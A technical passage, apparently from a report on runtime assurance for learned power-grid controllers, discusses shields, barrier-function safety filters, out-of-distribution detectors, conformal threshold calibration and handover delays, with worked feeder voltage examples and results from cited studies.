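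A feeder controller that keeps its own count of the tap position would have the same problem as the drone's planner. After the shield blocks a move from position 6 to 7, the controller may command position 8, two moves away. Zhang's controller reads the actual positions every hour, so its next command starts from the right place. A modeler needs to know which kind of controller the feeders have, because one that keeps its own count can turn one unsafe proposal into a long series of corrections.

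After a shield corrects an output, it can't determine which allowed output the controller should have produced, so it tracks all the possibilities and narrows them down later. It may have to track any subset of the situations in the rules, so the worst-case time to build it grows exponentially with the number of situations. Humphrey and colleagues built a shield for nine situations in about half a second, but one for 115 situations took 690 seconds. A shield for one tap changer is easy to build, and 200 identical feeders can each use a copy of the same shield. Building a single shield that covers all 200 feeders and their shared transmission voltage is infeasible.

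### Safety filters

A safety filter does the same job for continuous commands. It uses a barrier function $h$ like the certificates of Damare and colleagues, which had to satisfy an inequality while the backup was in control. A filter applies the inequality to every command and chooses the closest one that satisfies it:

$$u^* = \arg\min_{u \in C} \|u - u_L\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)^T f(x,u) + \sigma(h(x)) \ge 0$$

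Here $u_L$ is the learned controller's proposal and $C$ is the set of commands that the devices can carry out. As before, $f$ is the rate at which the state changes, and $\sigma$ sets how fast $h$ may fall. If the command enters $f$ linearly, the inequality has the form $b^T u \le c$. If the devices also have no limits, the filter needs no solver, because *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) gives the answer directly:

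$$u^* = u_L - \frac{\max(0,\; b^T u_L - c)}{\|b\|^2}\, b$$

On the feeder, let $e$ be the voltage deviation in percent, $h = 5 - e$ the margin below the upper limit, and $\sigma(h) = 0.2h$ per minute. Rising solar output pushes the voltage up by 0.5 points a minute, and the learned controller proposes an inverter command $u$ that adds another 0.1. The filter requires $0.5 + u \le 0.2(5 - e)$. At +2%, the right side is 0.6, so the proposal passes unchanged. At +4%, it is 0.2, so the filter lowers $u$ by 0.4 to −0.3.

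The number 0.2 is a tuning choice. If it were 1, the same proposal would pass until the voltage reached +4.4%. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts barrier filters with filters that use only a set of safe states, which typically do nothing until the system reaches the edge of the set. The paper combines the two approaches in a filter with a single parameter that sets how early it intervenes.

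The strongest recent test on a power grid used conventional controllers. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, added filters to inverters with ordinary droop control on a standard 39-bus test network. The ideal filter solves one optimization problem for the whole network and requires the state of every generator. They approximated it with a small filter at each inverter that uses only the local frequency and its rate of change. They tested the filters by suddenly adding 525 MW of load at three buses. Without the filters, the frequency at several inverters fell below the test's limit of 0.07 Hz under nominal. With them, it stayed within the limit, whether the network had five inverters and five generators or seven inverters and three generators.

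The result depends on how quickly each filter reacts. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese found no violations for filter time constants up to about 0.012 seconds. Beyond that, violations appeared and grew, sooner in the detailed model than in the simplified one used for the design. A cascade simulation with steps of 0.1 seconds can't represent a lag that short. If the modeler applies the ideal filter at each step, the simulated filters will perform better than real ones.

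The filter's formula does not depend on how the proposed action was computed, so the filter can also guard a neural network. *Grid-Forming Control with Assignable Voltage Regulation Guarantees and Safety-Critical Current Limiting* (2026) uses this property to cap an inverter's current under any controller whose output varies smoothly enough with the state, a condition that ordinary neural networks meet.

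### What changes in a simulation

A shielded feeder stays under learned control in the five-condition machine, so the modeler doesn't have to simulate a handover or a return. At each step, the simulation should record whether the shield corrected the action, how far the corrected action was from the proposed one, and whether any allowed action existed.

The simulation should also record how close each feeder is to its limit. If the solar push in the filter example continues and the controller keeps making the same proposal, the filter slows the voltage rise but doesn't reverse it. Starting from +2%, the voltage reaches about +4.6% after ten minutes and +4.95% after twenty, where it stays as long as the push lasts. The feeder is still within its limit, but a rise of 0.1 points in the transmission voltage would take it over. A backup that steers the voltage toward nominal would leave much more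 room. A count of violations alone doesn't distinguish 200 feeders at +4.95% from 200 feeders at zero.

Shields can also affect the rest of the network by limiting the services that devices provide to the grid, such as frequency support. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) notes a gap in understanding how filters do this. For example, a feeder whose filter is holding the local voltage down may be unable to supply reactive power when the transmission network needs it.

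The number of corrections shows how much of a good result comes from the shield. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, simulated learned controllers that can disconnect lines on a 14-bus grid. The shield simulates each proposed action one step ahead and vetoes it if any line would overload. Malik forced a line out of service in each of 20 runs, which lasted at most 200 steps:

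| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading (1 = limit) | Average vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, no shield | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Learned, with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level learned, with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield tripled the simple controller's survival time, but the two-level controller hardly needed it. On a larger, 118-bus grid, the simple controller survived every run without a shield, so that test can't show whether shielding prevents collapse. The paper is also rough, with a leftover note to replace two figures and two conflicting descriptions of the shield. In the main text, the shield chooses the safe action nearest to the proposed one, while in the appendix it replaces a vetoed action with doing nothing.

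### When no allowed action exists

Doing nothing can be unsafe. After a line trips, the remaining lines may already be overloaded, and according to Malik's appendix, the controller's only other option is to disconnect another line. In that situation, a shield can veto every bad proposal without relieving the overload, which may explain why the shielded simple controller still averaged a peak loading of 1.14.

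Device limits are a common reason that no command satisfies the inequality. Suppose the inverters in the filter example can lower the voltage by at most 0.2 points a minute. Against a solar push of 0.5, the voltage rises by at least 0.3 a minute whatever the filter does. The inequality allows that rise only up to a voltage of +3.5%. Above +3.5%, no available command satisfies the inequality, and the voltage breaks the limit within five minutes. Changing the tuning doesn't help, because at the limit the inverters would have to cancel the whole push. The function $h$ is a valid barrier function only if some available command satisfies the inequality at every safe state.

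Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese's safety proof assumes that the inverters can deliver any correction. When they imposed power limits, the corrections at two buses required more power than the inverters there could supply, and the frequency at one of these buses, bus 36, fell below its lower limit. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) lists open questions for such filters, including whether an allowed action exists under device and energy limits and whether the grid stays stable when filters interact with different devices.

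Some designs still define an output for this case. In Akter and Nazaripouya's framework, the correction program tries the capacitor banks first, then the battery's reactive power, then its active power. If these aren't enough, it tries other devices along the feeder and keeps the action that reduces the violations most. It stops when the violations are gone or it runs out of attempts, so the final action may still break a limit. *FAITH* (2026) trains a neural network to do the filtering, with a small penalty for changing the proposal and a much larger one for breaking a learned safety condition. The network therefore returns a command even when no action meets the condition, and its safety depends on the accuracy of what it learned. In a simulation, a step whose output breaks a limit or the learned condition should count as a shield failure.

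A more reliable solution is to give the shield a backup. If the shield allows only actions that keep the feeder in the backup's recoverable region, the backup's own action is always allowed there. The shield can send that action whenever it finds nothing closer to the proposal. If this continues for many steps in a row, the backup is effectively in control, and the modeler should treat the first of those steps as a handover. A backup can also use devices that the filter doesn't control. In the solar example, the violation comes five minutes after the filter runs out of allowed commands, which gives a tap changer that waits tens of seconds before moving time to act. If an outage pushes the feeder out of the recoverable region, even this shield may have no allowed action, and the remaining option may be to disconnect customers.

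In *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) propose leaving the deployed controller alone and certifying only that a trusted recovery mode can still take over, which is the Simplex idea with a new certificate. They argue against making the deployed controller itself satisfy a safety condition, because such a condition needs an accurate model at the edge of the safe range, where models are least reliable. They compute a tube of states around the recovery mode's planned path and prove that after a switch from anywhere in the tube, the distance to the path shrinks exponentially.

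In 20 simulated quadrotor flights past an obstacle of uncertain size, a standard filter crashed every time. A filter that blends in commands from a backup succeeded every time, with an average flight of 6.7 seconds. The certified switch also succeeded every time and took 5.2 seconds, though it passed closer to the obstacle. The crashes are weak evidence against filters in general, because the standard filter was set to avoid only a ball of radius 0.30 meters, while the obstacle measured at least 0.66 meters in every direction. They show that a filter's protection depends on the accuracy of its model. The backup filter is a fairer comparison, and the switch's advantage over it was speed. None of the flight controllers was learned.

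The certificate also shows how large a disturbance the recovery can withstand. If the recovery mode shrinks the distance at rate $\gamma$ and the tube has radius $r$, the disturbance may push outward at a rate of at most $\gamma r$. For example, if a feeder's backup pulls the voltage back at a rate of 0.2 per minute and the tube reaches 3 points either side of nominal, the limit is 0.6 points a minute. The certificate covers a solar push of 0.5 points a minute, under which the voltage would settle no more than 2.5 points from nominal, but it does not cover a push of 0.7.

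## Out-of-distribution detectors as the trigger

The Simplex rule and most shields need a model of the plant because they predict where a proposed action would take the feeder. An out-of-distribution detector doesn't need one, because it scores how much the current situation differs from the training data. The switch activates the backup when that score is high enough. Engineers can therefore use a detector on a feeder whose equations they know only roughly. However, the Simplex safety theorem doesn't cover such a switch, so the protection depends on the detector's error rates.

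### Scores, thresholds and alarms

A detector turns each situation into one number. Suppose a feeder's evening load averaged 4 MW in the training data, with a standard deviation of 0.5 MW. A simple detector could score each evening by its distance from that average in standard deviations, so an evening at 5.5 MW scores 3. With a threshold of 2.5, that evening raises an alarm, but an evening at 5 MW, which scores 2, does not. The Mahalanobis distance extends this to many measurements and accounts for correlations between them. Other detectors score how rarely similar situations occur in the training data, how badly a model predicted the feeder's next state, or how much several networks disagree.

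Let $S$ be the score and $\tau$ the threshold. The two basic error measures are

$$\text{miss rate} = P(S < \tau \mid \text{dangerous}), \qquad \text{false alarm rate} = P(S \ge \tau \mid \text{normal}).$$

Raising the threshold increases the miss rate and lowers the false alarm rate. For example, suppose three dangerous evenings score 5, 7 and 9, and four normal ones score 1, 2, 4 and 6. A threshold of 5 catches every dangerous evening but also gives a false alarm on one of the four normal ones. A threshold of 7 gives no false alarms but misses one of the three dangerous evenings.

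Researchers often summarize a detector without choosing a threshold, usually by its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous situation scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. In the example, the dangerous evening scores higher in 11 of the 12 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.92. Random guessing gives 0.5. A switch has to use one threshold, so the false alarm rate at 95% detection is closer to practice. It is the share of normal cases that raise an alarm when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the dangerous cases. Detection delay is the number of control steps between the start of a fault and the first alarm.

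Most studies label situations as usual or unusual rather than normal or dangerous, so their detection figures can greatly overstate how well a detector finds danger.

### A threshold set from known bad cases

Zhang's distribution-network study is the closest match to the hypothetical utility. In it, disagreement among neural networks triggers the switch to an optimizer. The larger of its two test cases is a low-voltage network with 907 buses, where the learned controller sets 286 commands each hour.

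The networks behind the score predict a proposed action's total future reward, which is lower when operation costs more or breaks limits. Each prediction is a whole probability distribution, since load and sunshine make the outcome uncertain even for a well-trained network. If there are $B$ predictions, $q_b(p)$ is the $p$-th quantile of prediction $b$, and $\bar q(p)$ is the average of these quantiles over all $B$ predictions, the score is

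$$E = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\int_0^1 \big(q_b(p)-\bar q(p)\big)^2\,dp.$$

The width of each prediction doesn't affect the score. On a day of passing clouds, all the networks may predict the same broad range of outcomes, and the score is near zero. If half of them predict a reward around −10 and the other half around −20, with distributions of the same shape, each prediction is 5 away from the average and the score is 25. Zhang measures the width of the predictions separately, as an indicator of ordinary risk.

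A score of 25 has no fixed meaning because the scale differs between trained groups of networks, so Zhang uses known bad cases to set a separate threshold for each group. These come from simulated load surges, lost solar output, price spikes and similar events that the training did not include. For each situation, Zhang measures two gaps between the learned controller and a reference controller, the excess constraint cost (the extra penalty for broken limits) and the lost reward. A situation counts as bad when the gap is more than three times the tolerance for an acceptable one.

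The threshold is then a quantile of the bad cases' scores:

$$\tau = \hat Q_{\epsilon}\big(\{E_s : s \text{ is a bad case}\}\big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the miss tolerance. With 100 bad cases and a tolerance of 10%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score, so about 90 of the 100 would trigger the backup. The optimizer that then takes over treats tap and capacitor positions as whole numbers and loosens the power-flow equations into a form that solvers handle reliably. The optimizer has limits of its own, but this experiment mainly tests the trigger.

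Zhang found that with a miss tolerance of 10%, the fallback ran in 75.8% of held-out day-long episodes, removed 94.0% of the excess constraint cost, and recovered 90.7% of the lost reward. With a tolerance of 20%, it ran in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88.0% of the excess cost.

A fair comparison for Zhang's trigger is one that picks episodes at random. If the optimizer removes all the excess cost wherever it runs, a random trigger that ran it in 75.8% of episodes would leave 24.2% of the excess cost, while Zhang's left 6.0%. At the 20% tolerance, a random trigger would leave 38.5%, while Zhang's left 12.0%. The score finds the costly days, but the optimizer runs on most days. The missed cases also seem milder than average. If the miss rates on the held-out episodes matched the tolerances, the missed 10% of bad cases carried 6% of the excess cost and the missed 20% carried 12%, so a missed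 case had about 60% of the excess cost of an average bad case.

Zhang does not report how many of the held-out episodes were ordinary days, so the 75.8% is not a false alarm rate. The threshold rule fixes the miss rate on the known bad cases and uses no ordinary days, so it does not control the false alarm rate. A modeler who copies the rule has to measure false alarms separately.

Zhang also compared the score with four standard novelty detectors, which measure only how unusual a situation is. The comparison has two parts. One is how well each detector separates unusual days from usual ones. The other is the rank correlation between the score and the harm done, which is 1 if the detector puts the days in exact order of harm and 0 if the order is unrelated to harm:

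| Detector | AUROC, unusual against usual | False alarms at 95% detection | Rank correlation with excess constraint cost | Rank correlation with lost reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang's disagreement score | 0.986 | 5.8% | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Kernel density | 0.977 | 5.9% | 0.11 | −0.17 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.976 | 6.0% | 0.09 | −0.17 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.973 | 6.4% | 0.04 | −0.22 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.967 | 8.4% | 0.08 | −0.16 |

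The novelty detectors separate unusual days about as well as Zhang's score, but they are almost no help in predicting which of those days will go badly. Their correlations with constraint cost vary by 0.3 or more between trained models, so they could easily be zero. A Mahalanobis detector can flag a hot evening as unusual, but the learned controller may handle it well.

The detection figures for Zhang's score use 11 networks. With five, its AUROC was 0.979, slightly above kernel density's, but its false alarm rate at 95% detection rose to 7.8%. A modeler therefore can't infer a detector's false alarm rate from its AUROC.

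### Fault type, severity and delay

Zhang reports one detection figure for all unusual days. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) separates results by type of fault. It uses LunarLander, a simple simulation in which a neural network lands a spacecraft with four engine commands. LunarLander has little in common with voltage control on a feeder, except that in both, the controller's actions help determine the detector's later inputs. Mittag and colleagues fitted eight detectors to 30 fault-free runs, then injected each of nine types of fault into 20 runs. Runs lasted up to 500 steps and the fault began at step 166, leaving up to 334 steps for an alarm.

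They compared each score after the fault with the score at the same step of a matching fault-free run. This matters because scores can drift during a run even when nothing is wrong. On a feeder, for example, scores might climb every evening as the load rises. One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories diverge, had an AUROC of 0.901 before this correction and 0.539 after it.

The table gives the detector with the highest AUROC for each fault type. The rolling-window detector summarizes recent readings with statistics such as averages and slopes. The transition model predicts the next state from the current state and action, and its score is the prediction error.

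| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Average delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | Rolling window | 0.999 | 0.0% | 0.1 |
| Sensors dropping to zero | Rolling window | 0.998 | 0.0% | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Rolling window | 0.999 | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| Stuck actuator | Kernel density | 0.919 | 50.9% | 45.3 |
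| Plant responds too strongly | Transition model | 0.927 | 17.0% | 297.3 |
| Response drifts gradually | Transition model | 0.869 | 48.7% | 326.1 |
| Late readings | Transition model | 0.697 | 84.6% | 322.8 |
| Wrong response to one command only | Transition model | 0.636 | 87.6% | 334.0 |

Corrupted readings were easy to detect, except for late ones, but changes in how the equipment responds were much harder. On a feeder, a noisy voltage meter would raise an alarm at once, while a capacitor bank that has the wrong effect each time it switches would raise almost none. Late readings are hard to detect because a voltage from ten minutes ago still looks normal. Hodge and colleagues list other causes a modeler could add, such as a software module that expects Celsius and receives Fahrenheit, or more rain than the designers allowed for.

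Severity mattered about as much as fault type. The simulator makes the plant respond too strongly by multiplying every change in the spacecraft's state. When the changes were 15% larger than normal, the transition model's AUROC was 0.608, and catching 95% of the faulty steps meant false alarms on 69.5% of the normal ones. When the changes were 2.2 times their normal size, the AUROC was 0.927 and the false alarm rate was 17.0%.

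The transition model had the highest average AUROC over the nine faults, at 0.874. It was also the slowest to raise an alarm, taking an average of 272 steps of the 334-step window, and it never raised one for the fault that affects only one command. The rolling-window detector had the second-highest AUROC, at 0.839, and took an average of 49 steps. The transition model was slow because its threshold was the highest score it had produced on held-out fault-free data, and its scores for most faults reached that threshold late in the run or never.

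The average of 272 steps also combines late alarms with missed ones, because Mittag and colleagues counted a run with no alarm as a delay of 334 steps. A detector that always alarms after 272 steps would have this average, but so would one that never alarms in 80% of runs and alarms after about 24 steps in the rest. In a cascade simulation, the first might be too late on every feeder, while the second would save about a fifth of them. A modeler therefore needs the share of runs with no alarm and the distribution of delays in the remaining runs.

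The threshold can change the delay a great deal. A follow-up, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), compared 15 detectors on six simulated tasks, including walking robots, and set each threshold at the 95th percentile of the detector's scores on fault-free data. The transition model now raised an alarm after 12.5 steps on average. Part of the improvement may come from the choice of faults, since the main comparison used only the four types that the researchers could control in all six tasks. It left out late readings and the wrong response to one command, which had been the hardest to detect.

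Averaging the score over time can also lengthen the delay. For the follow-up's new detector at a medium severity, averaging over the last 20 steps raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but lengthened the delay from 2.2 steps to 6.2. On a feeder with hourly control, four extra steps would be four hours, so a modeler needs to check how long a step lasts before reusing a delay measured in steps.

### Needless handovers

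A 95th-percentile threshold means that about 5% of fault-free steps raise an alarm, and the follow-up measured that rate for nearly all its detectors. The number of handovers this causes depends on whether the alarms come singly or in runs. If a feeder's controller acts every minute, about 72 steps in a fault-free day raise an alarm. Independent alarms would start about 68 separate handovers per feeder per day, while alarms in 20-minute runs would start between three and four.

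The follow-up contains good evidence that alarms come in runs. If false alarms occurred independently on 5% of steps, even a useless detector would raise an alarm by chance about 19 steps after a fault on average. The detector based on diverging trajectories had the usual 5% false alarm rate, yet took 225 steps on average to raise an alarm after a fault. That is hard to explain unless its alarms cluster, with long gaps between them.

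Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, found a similar gap between per-step and per-episode results. They monitored a large neural network that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. Their best monitor identified the steps shortly before a failure with an AUROC of 0.972. On unaltered images, it had a warning active for only 2.63% of steps, but it issued an average of 3.32 separate warnings per episode. Some of them may have been justified, since the robot completed only 57 of 100 tasks on these images. If each warning caused a handover, though, the monitor would still interrupt the controller several times per task.

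Zhang's figure of 5.8% at 95% detection counts whole days, so it converts directly. If one false alarm causes one handover, the 200 feeders produce

$$200 \times 0.058 \approx 12$$

needless handovers a day, or over 4,000 a year. Whether they spread evenly over the year or fall on the same few days depends on how far the detectors' errors are correlated.

Most alarms would be false. Suppose each of the 200 feeders has an unusual day once in 100 days. On an average day, two feeders have one and the detectors catch 1.9 of them, while the other 198 feeders produce about 11.5 false alarms, so only one alarm in seven is real. In the follow-up, Mittag and colleagues warn that operators learn to ignore a detector that raises false alarms, and a utility with these numbers might well raise the threshold. A simulation that uses the laboratory threshold would then understate the miss rate of the system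 in service.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets the threshold at the $k$-th lowest score among $n$ known bad cases, where $k$ is $\epsilon(n+1)$ rounded down. A new bad case then goes undetected with probability at most $\epsilon$.

The proof assumes only that the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of their scores is equally likely. With 99 old cases and a tolerance of 10%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. The new case is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and the detector misses it only if it lands in the lowest ten, which has a 10% chance. The proof holds even for a poor detector, which gets a very low threshold and raises alarms constantly. With fewer than nine bad cases, $k$ is zero, and only a detector that always raises an alarm can meet a 10% tolerance.

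Zhang's quantile rule is almost identical, though Zhang does not claim this guarantee for it. Applying the same method to normal cases limits the false alarm rate but not the miss rate.

The guarantee covers the average over all bad cases, not each type separately. If one in ten of the hypothetical utility's bad cases is a faulty capacitor bank, a detector that misses all of those and catches every other bad case still meets the 10% miss tolerance.

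Control data also tend to break the assumption. Hourly scores from one hot day rise and fall together, so 24 of them carry far less information than 24 independent cases. The mix of inputs can also change while the right response to each input stays the same, as when a camera system trained on daytime pictures runs at night. Hodge and colleagues call this covariate shift, and it is enough by itself to make new scores differ from old ones.

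The effect can be large. Suppose the scores of bad cases follow a bell curve, and the threshold sits at the lowest 10%, which is 1.28 standard deviations below the average. If bad cases in a new summer score one standard deviation lower on average, the threshold is only 0.28 standard deviations below their average, and the miss rate rises from 10% to 39%. Mahato and Ren treat their threshold as a calibration rule, not a safety guarantee, for the same reasons. The guarantee is weakest on hot evenings with load patterns outside the training data, which are the events the utility cares about most.

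Adaptive conformal inference avoids the assumption by adjusting the threshold during operation. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, use it for controllers whose plant is unknown and may change. A model predicts how far inside its limits the system will be after a proposed action, and the action is allowed only if the prediction exceeds a safety margin. The margin is the $1-\delta$ quantile of past prediction errors. One step later, the system's true position is known, and the method updates $\delta$:

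$$\delta_{k+1} = \delta_k + \gamma(\alpha - e_k).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target error rate, $\gamma$ is a step size, and $e_k$ is 1 if the latest prediction error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. An error lowers $\delta$, which widens the margin. Over a long run, the share of errors converges to $\alpha$ even if conditions keep changing.

The long-run average error rate can be acceptable even if many errors fall in a single evening. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, each error lowers $\delta$ by 0.009. Starting from 0.1, it takes 12 errors in a row to push $\delta$ below zero, where the method applies the largest possible margin. If the controller acts hourly, those errors take 12 hours, longer than the evening. With $\gamma = 0.05$, three errors are enough, but the margin also varies more on ordinary days.

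The standard update also treats a near miss the same as a disaster. Wu and colleagues replace $e_k$ with $e_k(1+\beta c_k)$, where $c_k$ is the cost of any broken limit on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that the long-run frequency of violations is then at most $\alpha$ and their average cost at most $\alpha/\beta$. In a simulated test with a hill-climbing car and $\alpha = 0.1$, violations fell from 5.98% of steps under the standard update to 1.53%. The guarantee still holds only in the long run, and the analysis assumes that some action always satisfies the margin. Wu and colleagues rely on a recovery controller, such as emergency braking, to provide that action, so the guarantee needs a working backup.

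This kind of update suits prediction errors, which the monitor can check at the next step. It is harder to apply to a score like Zhang's, because once the backup has taken over, nobody observes what the learned controller would have done, so the monitor can't check whether the alarm was needed.

### A model of one detector

The simplest way to put a detector into a simulation is to give it a 5% chance of missing the fault at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance that it misses ten steps in a row is then

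$$0.05^{10} \approx 10^{-13}.$$

No real detector achieves this. The transition model in *OOD-RL-Bench* missed the same fault for 334 steps in all 20 runs. If a detector classifies a capacitor bank's behavior as normal at one step, it will probably do the same at the next.

Failed detections are far more likely when misses persist from one step to the next. Suppose the miss rate is still 5% at any given step, but a detector that has just missed the fault has a 95% chance of missing it again. The chance of ten misses in a row is then $0.05 \times 0.95^9$, or about 3%. If all 200 feeders had a fault, a cascade model with persistent misses would show a failed detection on about six of them, while a model with independent misses would in practice show none.

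A more convenient version samples the detector's response once per fault. When a fault of type $j$ and severity $x$ begins, the feeder moves to the undetected-fault condition of the five-condition machine. With probability $m_j(x)$, the detector never raises an alarm. Otherwise the simulation draws a delay from $F_{j,x}$ and starts the handover when the delay ends. If the fault gets much worse in the meantime, the simulation should draw again at the new severity. False alarms need a two-state process that switches between quiet and alarm and matches the measured false alarm rate and average length of a run. The rate and length can vary with the time of day if the scores do.

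To get these numbers, the modeler can run the learned controller and detector on one simulated feeder, inject faults of each type at several severities, and record the time of the first alarm, if any. Severity should reflect the harm the fault would do, because Zhang's results suggest that a novelty detector's miss rate may not fall as harm increases. Twenty runs without a miss are still consistent with a true miss rate of 14%, and ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 runs without a miss. Extra steps within a run don't help much. In the follow-up, Mittag and colleagues went further and counted each independently trained controller as a single observation, because all of its runs share the same behavior and the same fitted detectors.

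The detector only helps if the alarm comes while the backup can still recover the feeder. If $T(x)$ is the time a fault of severity $x$ takes to push the feeder out of the recoverable region, the probability of an alarm in time is

$$c_j(x) = \big(1-m_j(x)\big)\,F_{j,x}\big(T(x)\big).$$

The detector's contribution to coverage need not rise with severity, because severe faults are easier to detect but leave less time to respond. In a hypothetical example, a fault pushes the voltage steadily away from nominal, the backup can recover the feeder up to a deviation of 3%, and the delay follows an exponential distribution with a mean of two minutes.

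| Voltage drift (points per minute) | Time available (minutes) | Probability of no alarm | Probability of an alarm in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 5 | 20% | 73% |
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 2% | 52% |

The detector does best against moderate faults. It misses most of the slow ones, and it catches nearly all the fast ones but often too late. A modeler who measured coverage at a drift of 0.6 and used 73% for every fault would overstate the protection against both slow and fast faults. In a cascade, the error for fast faults matters more, because each feeder or line that fails can strengthen the disturbance on the remaining feeders.

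## The handover: delay, transients and switching back

The alarm starts the handover, but the fault keeps acting on the feeder until the backup's first command takes physical effect. This delay has four parts: detection, from the start of the fault to the alarm; decision, until the backup has a command ready; communication, until the command reaches the device; and actuation, until the device changes the voltage. Settling follows, while the backup steadies the feeder.

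If the fault begins at time $t_0$ and $x(t)$ is the feeder's state, a safe handover requires

$$x(t_0 + T_{det} + T_{dec} + T_{com} + T_{act}) \in R,$$

where $R$ is the backup's recoverable region. The sum omits settling because $R$ contains only states from which the backup keeps the feeder safe throughout. If the engineer computed $R$ with a backup model that already includes the actuation delay, the sum should stop at communication, or the simulation will count that delay twice.

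### A budget in seconds

The fastest fault in the detector example pushes the voltage away from nominal by 2 percentage points a minute, and the backup can recover the feeder from a deviation of up to 3%. Suppose the alarm comes after one minute, at +2%, and decision and communication take 5 seconds each. A backup that acts through inverters, which respond within a second, takes effect 11 seconds after the alarm, at about +2.4%, so the handover is safe. A backup that acts through a tap changer with a 45-second wait takes effect 55 seconds after the alarm, at about +3.8%, which is beyond the 3% limit.

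The formula for an alarm in time therefore needs a correction. If $d$ is the delay from the alarm to the backup's first effect, the chance that the backup acts in time is

$$c_j(x) = \big(1-m_j(x)\big)\,F_{j,x}\big(T(x)-d\big).$$

With the same miss rates and detection delays as before, the probabilities become:

| Voltage drift (points per minute) | No handover delay | 11 seconds | 55 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
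| 0.2 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 73% | 73% | 70% |
| 2.0 | 52% | 47% | 25% |

The tap changer's wait hardly matters for slow faults and halves the protection against fast ones.

Detection time also depends on how often the monitor runs. A monitor that runs once an hour, as in Zhang's simulation, can add nearly an hour of delay. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (Nigam and Talcott, 2023) automates proofs that the monitor samples often enough and that the system returns to a lower level of risk within a set time.

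The monitor also takes time to compute, and the plant's state changes while it does. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) proposes using the plant model to calculate in advance how long each safety check stays valid, so that a scheduler needs only that duration during operation. If a check is valid for 60 seconds and the next one takes 10, the scheduler has to start the next one within 50 seconds. The method includes a final fallback for when no new result is available.

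The Simplex forward rule looks one control period ahead, which assumes that the backup can act by then. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) tested that assumption on a simulated path-following robot, in four sets of 1,000 runs. The robot always stayed within the permitted meter of its path, so one step was enough when the monitor's model matched the plant. Extra delay can make one step too short. The microgrid switch of Damare and colleagues came about 9 milliseconds before the voltage limit, so a communication delay of 10 milliseconds would have removed the entire margin.

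A simple remedy is to widen the margin in the shrunken-region check that Phan and colleagues list, which allows for one step of movement, so that it also covers the delay. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-step margin for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 meter of its path. In simulations, the backup kept the robot within 0.681 meters of the path when started from any state in the backup's region. The robot moves at most 0.05 meters per control period, so the monitor switches to the backup at 0.631 meters. Another 0.2 seconds of delay at the top speed of 1 meter per second would lower that threshold to 0.431 meters.

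Even so, the robot reached 0.936 meters in a test with a deliberately undertrained network, which was within the limit but well past the 0.681 meters that the analysis had predicted. Jäger and colleagues blame the test track's sharp corners, which their 100 random paths did not cover. A modeler who takes a recoverable region from simulations should expect similar underestimates on feeders.

The latest useful moment for a handover also depends on the fallback, so a deadline measured with one backup may be wrong for another. *RESCUE* (2026) examined failed runs of neural networks that control robots and tested from saved points in each run whether the task was still recoverable. For one network, letting it continue met the recovery criterion at some point in 14 of 66 failures, and a scripted recovery did so in 33. In the 13 failures where both could work, the last recoverable point came a median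 of 40 steps later with the script. For another network, each option could rescue 25 of 55 failures, but the median last recoverable point came earlier with the script, at step 70 instead of step 90.

### Jumps in the command

A handover can disturb the feeder even when it comes in time, because the backup rarely computes the same command as the network it replaces. The problem is worse for a backup with memory. Many conventional controllers compute

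$$u = Ke + I, \qquad \dot I = ke,$$

where $e$ is the voltage error and $I$ accumulates past errors, so that the controller can remove a lasting deviation. While the network is in charge, the backup's $I$ has no connection to what the equipment is doing.

Suppose a feeder's inverters lower the voltage by 2 points when they absorb reactive power at their full rating. The learned controller has them absorbing 40% of their rating, and the voltage is at +2.6%. The backup has $K$ = 5% of rating per point of voltage deviation, and $I$ starts at zero, so its first command is 13%. Absorption therefore falls by 27% of rating, which raises the voltage by about half a point, to +3.1%. The handover itself has pushed the feeder out of the recoverable region, even though the alarm came early enough.

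If the backup accumulates errors on standby, $I$ can grow past the inverters' limit before the handover. With $k$ = 5% of rating per point per minute, an hour at a harmless +0.5% adds 150% of rating to $I$. The backup then starts at the limit and stays there until $I$ has come back down.

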